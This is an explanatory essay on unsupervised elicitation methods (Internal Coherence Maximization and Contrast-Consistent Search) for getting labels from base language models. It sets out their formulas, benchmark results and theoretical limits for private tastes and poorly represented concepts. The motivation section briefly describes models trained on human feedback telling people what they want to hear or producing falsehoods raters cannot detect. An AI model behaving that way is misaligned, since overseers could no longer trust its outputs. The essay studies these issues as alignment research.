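# Eliciting labels from a language model's own consistency on subjective, personal and poorly represented concepts

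## How a model's consistency judgments become training labels

Suppose someone asks a language model which of two poems is better, without telling it that they always prefer the one that mentions the sun. The model could make all its answers consistent with one another and still miss this rule, because nothing in the poems or the question indicates it.

The example is a borderline case for unsupervised elicitation, a family of methods that try to get a language model to apply a concept it already has, without outside labels. A label is a judgment about one item, such as whether a claim is true or which of two replies is better. Developers need thousands of labels to train a model for a task, and they usually pay people to supply them. Unsupervised elicitation instead searches through the labels the model itself could give and keeps the most mutually consistent set. On several standard tests,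 these labels train a model almost as well as correct labels do. But those tests cover arithmetic, common misconceptions and helpful answers, which people have written about extensively. It is harder to elicit labels for private tastes, contested values, the outlook of groups that hardly appear in the training text, and distinctions that nobody has named.

### Base models and the supply of labels

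A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text but has not yet been trained as a chatbot. Given "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". Researchers get a judgment from it by writing a text whose natural next word is the judgment. One prompt in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) contains a question about cities with less rainfall than Boston, followed by the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less, and ends with "I think this Claim is". The researchers then compare the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False". The task description is the wording that states what the model is to judge. For pairs of chatbot replies, it was "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B".

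A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few labeled examples before the new case, and a many-shot prompt includes as many as the model can take in at once. The model's weights don't change; it picks up the pattern from the examples and continues it. Even examples with random labels help, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), because they show the model what the task is about and what form an answer takes. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting uses the model's own predictions from one round as the example labels in the next. It is related to the algorithm below but takes less compute.

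For most purposes, developers get labels from people, who write model answers for a base model to imitate or say which of two outputs they prefer. Developers often use these preferences to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then use its scores to train another model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model that imitates human text may reproduce human misconceptions, and that a model rewarded for text that looks true may produce falsehoods that the raters cannot detect. They did not expect larger models alone to solve this, because the problem comes from what the training rewards and has little to do with the model's ability. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary for the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Ankner and colleagues raised the concern that standard training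 might teach models more capable than their supervisors to tell people what they want to hear.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) note in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that good labels for moral questions are also scarce, partly because annotators disagree and partly because norms differ between societies and change over time. This differs from the problem of raters who cannot follow a difficult proof, since only the proof has a right answer. A method that needs no raters looks like a solution to both problems, but it helps to consider them separately.

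### The score

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes unlabelled examples, a task description and a simple rule about which labels contradict each other, and returns a label for every example. It uses a two-part score that applies to any complete or partial labelling.

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can infer each label from all the other labelled examples. Take one example out, put the rest into the prompt with their current labels, and read off the probability that the model gives to the missing label. Do this for every example in the labelled set D and add up the logarithms:

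P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. Probabilities never exceed one, so P(D) is at most zero, and it is close to zero when the model can predict each label from the rest with near certainty. This happens when the labels express a single idea the model recognises. Unfortunately, it also happens when every example is labelled "True", because a model given a hundred examples marked "True" will predict "True" for the next one.

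Logical consistency is there to block such cheap solutions. The rules are deliberately crude. Two different numerical answers to one sum cannot both be right; if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. The algorithm counts the violations:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

For this to work as a count of violations, c has to be 1 when the labels of two examples conflict and 0 when they do not. (Wen and colleagues describe c in words as a check that the labels *are* consistent, which read literally would turn the penalty into a reward.) The whole score is then

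U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

with α as a weight that Wen and colleagues set to 50 at the outset. That weight leans heavily towards predictability. The double sum counts each conflicting pair twice, so one contradiction costs 2 points, and an improvement of just 0.04 in the summed log-probabilities would pay for it. This fits what Wen and colleagues saw when they relied on the score alone: the search still left a good many contradictions behind. They therefore added a step that repairs contradictions directly.

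### The search

A thousand examples with two possible labels each can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, which is too many to try. ICM instead builds up a labelling piece by piece, using a method that borrows from simulated annealing. That search technique accepts some changes for the worse early on, to avoid getting stuck, and becomes stricter over time.

The search begins by giving random labels to about 8 examples and repairing any contradictions among them. It starts with a small number because the model performs near chance with no labelled examples, while randomly labelling the entire dataset usually gives the search a bad starting point from which it does not recover.

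The algorithm then repeatedly draws an example, which may be new or already labelled, so that it can correct earlier mistakes. It favours unlabelled examples that are logically related to labelled ones, such as another answer to an arithmetic problem already in the set, and raises their chance of selection by a factor of about 100. The model gives the example whichever label it finds more probable given all the others. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm considers every consistent way to label the two examples and adopts the one with the highest U(D) if it improves the score. It decides whether to keep the result only after this repair. A correct new label can therefore replace an older mistake that it contradicts, whereas comparing scores without the repair might have led the algorithm to reject the new label.

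The algorithm keeps any change that raises the score U(D), and keeps a change that lowers it with probability e^(Δ/T). Here Δ is the (negative) change in U(D), and T is a temperature that falls as the search proceeds. The temperature at step n is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), with a minimum of 0.01 that a search of realistic length never reaches.

Each new label adds a term of zero or less to P(D), so it can raise the score only by making the existing labels more predictable. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the other labels stay as predictable as before. With α at 50, the score drops by about 5.3 points. The algorithm would accept that drop with a probability of 0.59 at the first step, but under 0.02 by the thousandth. With α at 20, the probability of accepting the label at the thousandth step would still be 0.19. Wen and colleagues report that a large α usually gives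 better labels but can make the search reject too many of them. Where progress was slow, they lowered α to 20 or 30, judging by the speed on the training data and without looking at any correct labels.

For sets of 128 examples, the loop needed an average of 2 to 4 rounds per example. The finished labels can then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights.

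The basic version labels one example at a time, and all the labelled examples must fit into one prompt. For long conversations, Wen and colleagues wrote a variant that replaces the prompt with fine-tuning. It has the model label everything once, divides the data into several parts, trains a copy of the model on all parts but one, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. Within each group of logically connected examples, it keeps the label the model is most confident in and makes the others consistent with it. It then merges the parts and repeats the process. They used this variant to train a reward model, which they then used to train a chat assistant.

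### An example with four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works; to hack them is to make the check pass while the code stays broken.)

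These four comparisons can be labelled true or false in sixteen ways. Marking all four true makes each label easy to guess from the others, but the labels then contradict each other on both honesty and code. Requiring exactly one of each comparison and its reverse to be true leaves four labellings.

Two of those four labellings apply different standards to the two topics. One, for example, ranks honesty as more harmless than lying, but hacking the tests as more harmless than writing correct code. Someone who saw the judgment on honesty would guess wrongly about the code, so these labellings score low on mutual predictability. The other two labellings are opposites. In one, honesty and correct code are the more harmless options, so the labels are false, true, false, true. In the other, lying and hacking the tests are the more harmless options. Both obey the logical rule, and in both the judgment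 on one topic fits the judgment on the other.

The word "harmless" separates them. Given the model's understanding of that word, statements 2 and 4 are more likely to be both true than both false, so the sensible labelling wins. If a nonsense word replaced it, little would remain to break the tie. The preference for honesty was therefore in the model before the search began, and the task description drew on it. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that the pretrained model already contains the supervision such methods seem to do without.

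### How well the labels do

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks, using Meta's Llama 3 base models. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it marks answers true or false for questions on which many people hold false beliefs. In Alpaca, it decides which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. The training sets had about 2,000 to 2,600 examples each. For comparison, the researchers also trained on reference labels, which a study treats as correct (many papers call them "golden labels"), and on labels from OpenAI's commercial chat model GPT-4o, taking the majority of ten answers for each example.

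| Benchmark | Base model, zero-shot | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference) |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference) |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the method falls 1.1 points short of reference labels, with a spread of about half a point to one point between runs. This is striking for a method that used no labels. Wen and colleagues write that they distrusted the result at first and reran the experiment from a copy of the data with the labels removed.

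The last column means something different in the Alpaca row. The human labels in the Alpaca training set come from a single annotator per pair, while the test labels come from a majority vote of four. ICM therefore beat single annotators at predicting what a panel of four would decide. It may well beat a panel too, but this comparison does not show that.

Shrivastava and colleagues have since questioned which parts of the algorithm produce these figures. The figures do at least show that base models have far more usable knowledge of these three concepts than a bare prompt elicits.

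In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced a forerunner of ICM called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations at the end of each. It subtracts the "Yes" group's average activations from those of each "Yes" text, and the "No" group's average from those of each "No" text, so that the final word itself no longer distinguishes the two groups. It then fits a probe, a linear formula followed by a function that converts the result into a probability that the text is true. The fitting minimises [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², averaged over all questions, where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up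 to one, and the second keeps the probe from achieving this by giving one half for every text. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and took the better figure. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.2 for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7 for a probe trained with the labels. Wen and colleagues measured CCS at 67.0, 63.0 and 53.0 per cent on the three benchmarks above. They attribute the difference between CCS and ICM to mutual predictability, because many properties of a text obey simple logical rules, but fewer let a model predict every label from the rest.

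### Four ways to lack a target

Correct sums, true statements and helpful replies are easy to test, common in the training text and named in the task description. When a concept is rare in the training text, the task description doesn't name it, or something else interferes, a search for consistent labels can lack a target. This can happen for four reasons, which call for different remedies.

The person who loves poems that mention the sun has an unspecified preference. A language model can easily recognize such poems, but it has no reason to connect them with the word "better". When Wen and colleagues ran the test, ICM did no better than guessing. One more sentence in the task description would supply the missing information about this person's preference.

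An extra sentence in the prompt does not help with a weakly represented concept, one that the model has learned too poorly to apply reliably even when the prompt names it. The clearest cases involve personas, which are descriptions of a group or type of person whose values the model must predict. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer how people in various countries and political camps would answer survey questions. They found that it helped least with populations they describe as underrepresented in the pretraining text. The prompt already named the country, but results improved when the model was given a few real answers to the questions it was least certain about.

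Even when the model has the concept and the prompt names it, the labels can be wrong because of a competing feature, which is another property of the examples that also yields consistent labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) inserted a fictional character's opinion into film reviews and found that CCS and similar methods recovered that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked for the factual correctness of political statements, but most methods returned labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Since the prompt already asked for the right concept, a clearer prompt may not help. Someone has to either remove the competing feature or provide labels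 that distinguish it from the intended concept.

Finally, a question may have no shared answer. People who understand a question about taxation or punishment equally well, and who agree on every fact, can still disagree about what is right. The search then has no shared labelling to recover, however capable the model is, but ICM still labels every example. Canavan and colleagues argue that a sound method should give middling scores to political value claims and confident scores to mathematical ones, but none of the unsupervised methods they tested separated the two well. Asking what a particular group believes is right, rather than what is right, gives the question an answer, at least where the group has a majority view. It also brings back the risk that the model represents the group's views only weakly.

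Real tasks will often combine these cases. A thinly covered country may also have a well-known stereotype attached to it, so a weak concept competes with a strong one. The search gives no warning in any of the four cases, because U(D) measures how well the labels fit each other and has no term for whether they fit what the user wanted. Canavan and colleagues warn of silent failure because people turn to unsupervised methods when they have no correct labels to check against.

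The literature uses one word, "salient", for most of these distinctions, which blurs them. Wen and colleagues write that the sun preference is not salient to the model, meaning that nothing specifies it. Alizadeh and colleagues treat the salience of moral values in pretrained models as an open question, then test whether the models have moral concepts worth eliciting at all. Canavan and colleagues use the term comparatively, describing political leaning as more salient than truth. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, rank features by how strongly they show in a model's activations, and observe that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most salient feature need not be knowledge. In the LessWrong discussion of the ICM paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter applies the term to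 the effect of wording, suspecting that an odd prompt format made truth less salient on a set of news articles.

To cover these uses, salience can be defined as how readily a model uses a concept to label given inputs under a given task description. Truth can therefore be salient to a model in one dataset but not in another, or under one wording of the task but not the next. When a paper reports that a concept "was not salient", it means that the model did not use the concept in that setting. The remedy could be a better prompt, a few human labels, different examples or a decision about whose answer counts.

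## Theory: what consistency can and cannot determine

### Two users with opposite tastes

Suppose two people judge the same pairs of poems. One always prefers the poem that mentions the sun, and the other always prefers the poem that doesn't. The argument that follows does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

An unsupervised method receives inputs x, a model θ and a prompt t, and returns labels ŷ = M(x, θ, t). (If the method uses random numbers, hold those fixed too.) Since the user is not among the things the method receives, both people get the same labels. Write yᵢ for the label, 0 or 1, that the sun lover would give to pair i. The sun hater would give 1 − yᵢ, and each ŷᵢ matches exactly one of the two. Over any number of pairs, therefore,

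accuracy for the sun lover + accuracy for the sun hater = 1

and the average is 50%. This holds whatever the size of the model, the quality of the search or the number of unlabelled poems. It also holds for a reward model that a developer trains on the labels, because that model would give both people the same scores.

The argument determines only the average accuracy across the two people, not the accuracy for each. If a base model associates sunshine with good poetry, a method might reach 90% accuracy for the sun lover and 10% for the sun hater. The chance-level accuracy that Wen and colleagues measured on their sun poems is therefore a separate finding about one model and one set of poems.

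Most people disagree less than these two. If two users disagree on a share d of the items, the method can match both users' labels on the rest but only one user's label on each disputed item, so its average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. For two political camps that disagree about 30% of a set of statements, the maximum is 85%, and all the unavoidable errors fall on the contested statements.

To do better, the method needs information that differs between the users. A task description such as "the better poem is the one that mentions the sun" can supply it, because the sun lover's prompt then differs from the other user's. One label is also enough if the method knows that the user is one of these two people. Picking one user out of many takes more labels, since k yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2ᵏ users.

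Knowing which preference is more common also helps, but not for every user. If 80% of users love sun poems, the method can average 80% accuracy by following the majority, and no method can do better without further information. It then labels every pair correctly for the majority and incorrectly for the other 20%.

The same arithmetic applies to sums and facts, but it does no harm there because nobody needs labels that mark every correct sum as wrong. Logical consistency can also help to tell true labels from reversed ones. If a factual question has three different proposed answers, one of them right, reversing all the labels would mark two answers as true, which breaks ICM's rule for such questions. However, a set of preferences that obeys ICM's rule for comparisons still obeys it after every label is reversed, so logical consistency cannot distinguish a taste from its opposite.

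### How the score ranks concepts

ICM uses no information about users, but its score still ranks concepts. This example compares three ways of labelling four pairs of poems, each with a poem A and a poem B. None of the three breaks a logical rule, so I(D) is zero and the score is α times the sum of the log-probabilities, with α = 50. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Preferred poem | Labels for the four pairs | Probability of each label given the others | Score U(D) |
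|---|---|---|---|
| The better-crafted one | A, B, A, B | 0.95 | 50 × 4 × ln 0.95 ≈ −10.3 |
| The one that mentions the sun | A, A, B, B | 0.90 | 50 × 4 × ln 0.90 ≈ −21.1 |
| The one that doesn't mention the sun | B, B, A, A | 0.90 | 50 × 4 × ln 0.90 ≈ −21.1 |

Craft wins by about 11 points. The sun lover and the sun hater would each find two of the four labels wrong. More poems would not help either of them. With a thousand pairs and the same probabilities, craft would lead by about 2,700 points. The two sun rules may tie, as they do here, unless the model associates the sun with better or worse poems.

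But craft may not score highest. After a hundred examples that follow the sun rule, a model might predict the next label with a probability of 0.99, since it only has to look for one word. With craft, the probability might stay at 0.95, because some poems are about equally good. Each sun label would then lower the score by 0.5 points and each craft label by 2.6, so the sun rule would outscore craft. Other rules that are easy to apply, such as preferring the longer poem or the one that mentions the moon, might also outscore craft, as might the reverse of each rule. The highest score goes to whatever rule the model can infer most easily from the other labels, which may be one that nobody had in mind.

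In practice the search would seldom find such a rule. It starts from about eight random labels, and the chance that eight random labels all fit the sun rule is 1 in 256. The model's initial idea of a "better" poem then strongly influences the later labels. This protects users who want poems judged on craft, but the protection comes from the search procedure, not from the score.

### What the CCS loss leaves open

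CCS looks for a probe whose probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, p⁺ and p⁻, are consistent and confident. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet these conditions, so the conditions do little to determine which feature the probe finds. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model other than its knowledge would meet them.

Their first theorem concerns any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could record whether the answer is yes, whether the question has an even number of letters, or how a coin flipped for that question landed. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss is therefore as low as possible, and the probe's answers are exactly h.

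A real probe's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it can only approximate this construction. The second theorem covers such probes. Given any probe and any yes-or-no feature g, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from g. The altered probe answers according to g and has the same loss. For example, a question with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 has a consistency term of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. After the change, the values are 0.1 and 0.8, and the term is (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01.

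The proof requires a small correction to CCS. The original confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², falls from 0.04 to 0.01 in this example because an output near 0 lowers it but an output near 1 does not. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and used min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)² instead, which stays at 0.01.

Both theorems prove that certain probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express every such function or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe training finds also depends on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the model, but say that nobody has a robust argument that these will favour knowledge. Requiring the probe to be linear may rule out little, because an activation consists of thousands of numbers, and when these outnumber the texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of them.

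Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency rules would remove trivial features, such as the random word they added to the end of each text in one experiment, but not features that represent other people's beliefs. Representing what various political groups, cultures and celebrities believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs satisfy the same kinds of rules as knowledge does. Burns suggested in 2022 that there would be only a few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, but they offer no count, so the disagreement rests on which view seems more plausible.

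### Whether mutual predictability solves the problem

Wen and colleagues accept this criticism of CCS but argue that mutual predictability supplies what logical consistency lacks. Their answer holds for labels decided by a coin toss. With the four poem pairs, a model can do no better than give each such label a probability of 0.5, and the score is about −139. Nearly all possible labellings of a large dataset are just as patternless. ICM's score puts them far below any recognisable concept, whereas CCS's loss cannot distinguish them from knowledge.

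Every labelling that the model can continue from examples remains a candidate. These include the sun rule, political leaning and the opinions of any group whose outlook the model has learned. A flat-earther's answers about geography are wrong in a predictable way, and a capable model could probably predict the next one after seeing fifty. The answers also need not contradict one another. The simulated believers in Farquhar and colleagues' argument can therefore do well on both parts of the ICM score. Whether the true answers score higher depends on how well the particular model predicts each set of answers.

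The first theorem has a counterpart for ICM. For any labelling that obeys the logical rules, we can imagine a model that predicts each of its labels with certainty, whatever else is in the prompt. For this model P(D) and I(D) are both zero, so the labelling gets the highest possible score. Since this holds for every rule-abiding labelling, the formula alone does not favour one that tracks truth over one that tracks craft or anything else. The ranking comes from the pretrained prior, which is the set of expectations a model has acquired from its training text before it sees any labels.

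The answer by Wen and colleagues thus moves the problem from the formula to the prior, which is an improvement for concepts that the prior favours. People often write about whether sums and facts are correct, and the GSM8K and TruthfulQA results suggest that base models' priors strongly favour correctness on such questions. Researchers have to check every other concept separately, and there is no reason to expect the prior to favour an arbitrary private taste.

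### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of what such a prior can achieve. They treat a labelling π as a single joint answer to all the questions, and define its coherence as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

χ(π) = Σₙ log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

The definition assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of real language models. It resembles ICM's mutual predictability, except that the model predicts each answer from only the earlier answers instead of from all the others.

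They illustrate it with a matter of taste. Suppose that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide evenly among four combinations of mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries, so each accounts for 17.5% of people. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, with a log probability of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51 for each of the others.

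Yet the most popular sauce is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, each chosen by 35% of people, compared with 30% for mayonnaise. Someone guessing a stranger's sauces would get each sauce right 35% of the time with mustard and ketchup, but only 30% of the time with the most coherent answer, mayonnaise on both. The most coherent answer is the likeliest complete set, but when tastes differ, another set can contain more correct answers on average.

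In this example, mutual predictability, unlike coherence, also does not depend on how common a combination of answers is. Everyone who puts mayonnaise on one food puts it on the other, so each answer predicts the other perfectly and the mutual predictability is 0. For mustard with ketchup it is −2, since each answer leaves a fifty-fifty choice about the other. These figures would be the same if mayonnaise lovers were only 1% of the population, but the coherence of their answers would fall to −6.6, well below the −2.0 of each other combination. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures are close when there are so many answers that a few more hardly change the model's predictions.

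The most coherent answers are also the ones with the shortest description. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, so −χ(π) is the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who can use the model to decode them.

Statisticians have long used description length for regularization, which means penalising complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't fit accidental patterns in a small set of labels. Qiu and colleagues analyse a learner that has N correct labels and chooses the answers with the highest value of

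accuracy on the N labels − √[(−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

P(π) is the probability of the answers under a prior, and δ is the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. If P comes from a language model, log₂ P(π) is the coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on all the questions differs from accuracy on the labelled ones by no more than the square-root penalty, whichever answers the learner chooses.

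Their Theorem 5.5 concerns the choice of prior. Let D be the distribution from which the correct answers come. For very small δ, and leaving out minor terms, the learner's accuracy is at least

average accuracy of answers drawn from D − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) − √(2 / (N log₂(1/δ))) × (H[D] + KL[D‖P])

H[D] is the entropy of D, a measure of how much the correct answers vary, and KL[D‖P] measures how badly the prior P approximates D. (The sign of H[D] in the published formula is the opposite of the one that follows from the proof.) Only the KL term depends on the prior, so the prior that best approximates D gives the best guarantee. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained language model is the best available prior, because it has learned from the largest sample.

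The theorem identifies the prior that gives the best lower bound in the worst case. The paper acknowledges that another form of regularization could still do better on typical problems, and it includes no experiment comparing the alternatives.

The theorem gives the same 50% limit for the sun lover and the sun hater. If each is equally likely to be the user, every labelling has an average accuracy of 50% under D, so the guarantee can't exceed that. This holds even when P equals D, because an exact distribution of tastes doesn't identify the user.

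The theorem also assumes that the learner has N correct labels, but ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues address this with Conjecture 5.9, in which the model's earlier training examples take the place of the labels. They conjecture that, with such a model as the prior and a suitable number of new questions, maximising coherence alone has asymptotically the same result as regularized training on those earlier examples. They give a formula for the number of questions. Their argument relies on two unproved approximations: that the total training loss grows roughly in line with accuracy times the number of examples, and that averages over questions become stable as the number of questions grows. They present the conjecture as an explanation of why these methods work in practice, and none of their theorems depends on it.

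### When the prior is poor for the wanted concept

The conjecture implies that adding unlabelled questions can make the labels less accurate. Qiu and colleagues recommend keeping the number of questions close to the effective number of similar examples the model has learned from. On a narrow subject, the questions can easily exceed that number, and the resulting loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. If the conjecture is right, a researcher who gets poor labels for a country that the training text hardly covers could make them worse by adding hundreds of unlabelled survey questions about that country.

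Another of their results indicates how many correct labels it takes to make up for a poor prior. If π* is the set of correct answers, the regularized learner's accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ(π*) + log₂ e

G is larger, and the learner needs more labels, when the correct answers are less coherent under the prior. The following figures for 100 poem comparisons are again illustrative. If the model predicts each craft label with probability 0.95, describing all 100 takes 7.4 bits. If singling out the sun rule takes 20 bits (odds of about one in a million) and the model then predicts each label with probability 0.99, the total is 21.4 bits. If the labels follow a taste that the model cannot predict at all, each takes a full bit, for a total of 100 bits.

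| The user's preference | Bits to describe 100 labels | Labels needed before the 95% guarantee rises above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Craft | 7.4 | about 41 |
| Mentions the sun | 21.4 | about 97 |
| A taste the model cannot predict | 100 | about 412 |

In the last case, the learner would need over four times as many labels as there are comparisons. These are worst-case figures, and a real learner may need far fewer.

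Qiu and colleagues also give a condition for relying on a prior that is only partly truthful. The full set of true answers must be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model, or the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. The truth doesn't have to be the model's most likely answer to every question.

This condition seems too weak for a method without labels. In the poem example, a set of answers drawn at random from the model would differ from the craft labels on about five of the 100 comparisons and would take 28.6 bits on average. The sun lover's labels take 21.4 bits, less than that average, so they meet the condition. But a search for the most coherent labelling would return the craft labels, which take only 7.4 bits.

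Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence might favour a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has absorbed so many facts that most false belief systems fit badly with its prior, though they leave open whether this is enough to single out one best set of answers. They add that mistaken ideologies have usually failed through incoherence, and cite the moral defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. In their account, however, the conflict arises when new observations or ideas come in. A search over a fixed set of questions introduces neither, and a slaveholder and an abolitionist could each have answered the same questions consistently.

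Coherence can also make answers worse without making them false. Qiu and colleagues gave Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, and had it repeatedly rewrite each answer in light of the others. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as an invitation to explore "biochemical becoming", which someone asking about photosynthesis is unlikely to want. The researchers measured style, not correctness, and they chose the setup in which the effect was clearest. The effect was less consistent in two other setups.

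### Why simplicity does not identify a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot count on the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour to reveal their true preferences. This is relevant to ICM if the most coherent labels are the ones with the shortest description. Their argument gives the observer much more information than ICM has, because the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

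Any reward function can fit the behaviour, because some planner would produce the same actions whatever the reward. Assuming that people are perfectly rational would narrow the choice, but the assumption is false. An observer might instead prefer the simplest combination of planner and reward, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can generate.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit a person's behaviour. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment. A third is that the person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option. A short program can turn any explanation that fits the behaviour into each of these, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation.

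Another explanation also fits the same behavior and is about as short as the true one. It reverses the reward and uses a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. For example, a sun hater who always picks the poem they like less makes the same choices as a sun lover. Simplicity therefore does not distinguish the preference from its opposite, as with the two sun rules in the ICM example.

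These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can convert one explanation into another, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, but they argue only informally that the true one is complicated. Their argument relies on the number and irregularity of human biases, and on evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, judge the same behaviour differently.

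They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. For example, anyone who treats a person's label as evidence of what that person prefers is assuming that people don't systematically choose what they dislike.

The proof does not carry over directly to ICM, because a language model's prior differs from a preference for short programs. The model has learned from text in which people often explain what others want and where they went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that such judgments often agree, and infer that people share normative assumptions. A base model may have learned many of these assumptions, which would help it interpret the choices of someone who loves sun poems. It would still need at least one of those choices, or a description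 of the preference, to distinguish this person from someone who hates sun poems.

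## Constructed tasks with no recoverable answer

Two experiments gave unsupervised methods tasks they could not solve. Wen and colleagues used a preference that only the researchers knew, so every question had a correct answer but the model had no way to find it. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value claims that have no agreed answer. Since nobody can score accuracy on such claims, the researchers measured the methods' confidence.

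### Poems that mention the sun

Wen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, to write pairs of poems. They designed the prompts and filtered the results so that only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun", and that poem was always the reference answer. They asked the base model, Llama 70B, only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, as they had expected.

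The limit for two users with opposite tastes did not guarantee this result, because it applies only to their average. Wen and colleagues say accuracy was at chance because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. That is probably right, but an average accuracy of 50% could have other explanations. ICM starts from random labels, so different runs can end with different labellings. It might have found the sun rule every time, but labelled sun poems as better in half the runs and worse in the other half. It might also have found no pattern.

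| What ICM found | Accuracy in a single run | Probability of each label given the others |
|---|---|---|
| A general idea of poetic quality | About 50% | High |
| The sun rule, in either direction | Near 100% or near 0% | Very high |
| No pattern | About 50% | About 50% |

The sun rule is worth checking for because the word "sun" is the only difference certain to appear in every pair. If ICM found the rule, the user would need to supply only one label, to show which direction is right. If ICM instead labeled the poems by general quality, the user would have to specify that the word "sun" matters.

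None of these explanations involves a lack of knowledge, since Llama 70B can surely recognise the word "sun". The preference is unspecified, and the test provides no evidence about weakly represented concepts. Wen and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that ICM cannot elicit any concept or skill that is not "salient" to the model.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control would be to name the preference in the task description. If ICM's accuracy then rose to nearly 100%, it had failed only because the prompt left the preference out. Researchers could repeat the test with a concept the model has hardly learned, such as the rules of a verse form from a sparsely documented language. Naming the verse form in the prompt should help much less than naming the preference did.

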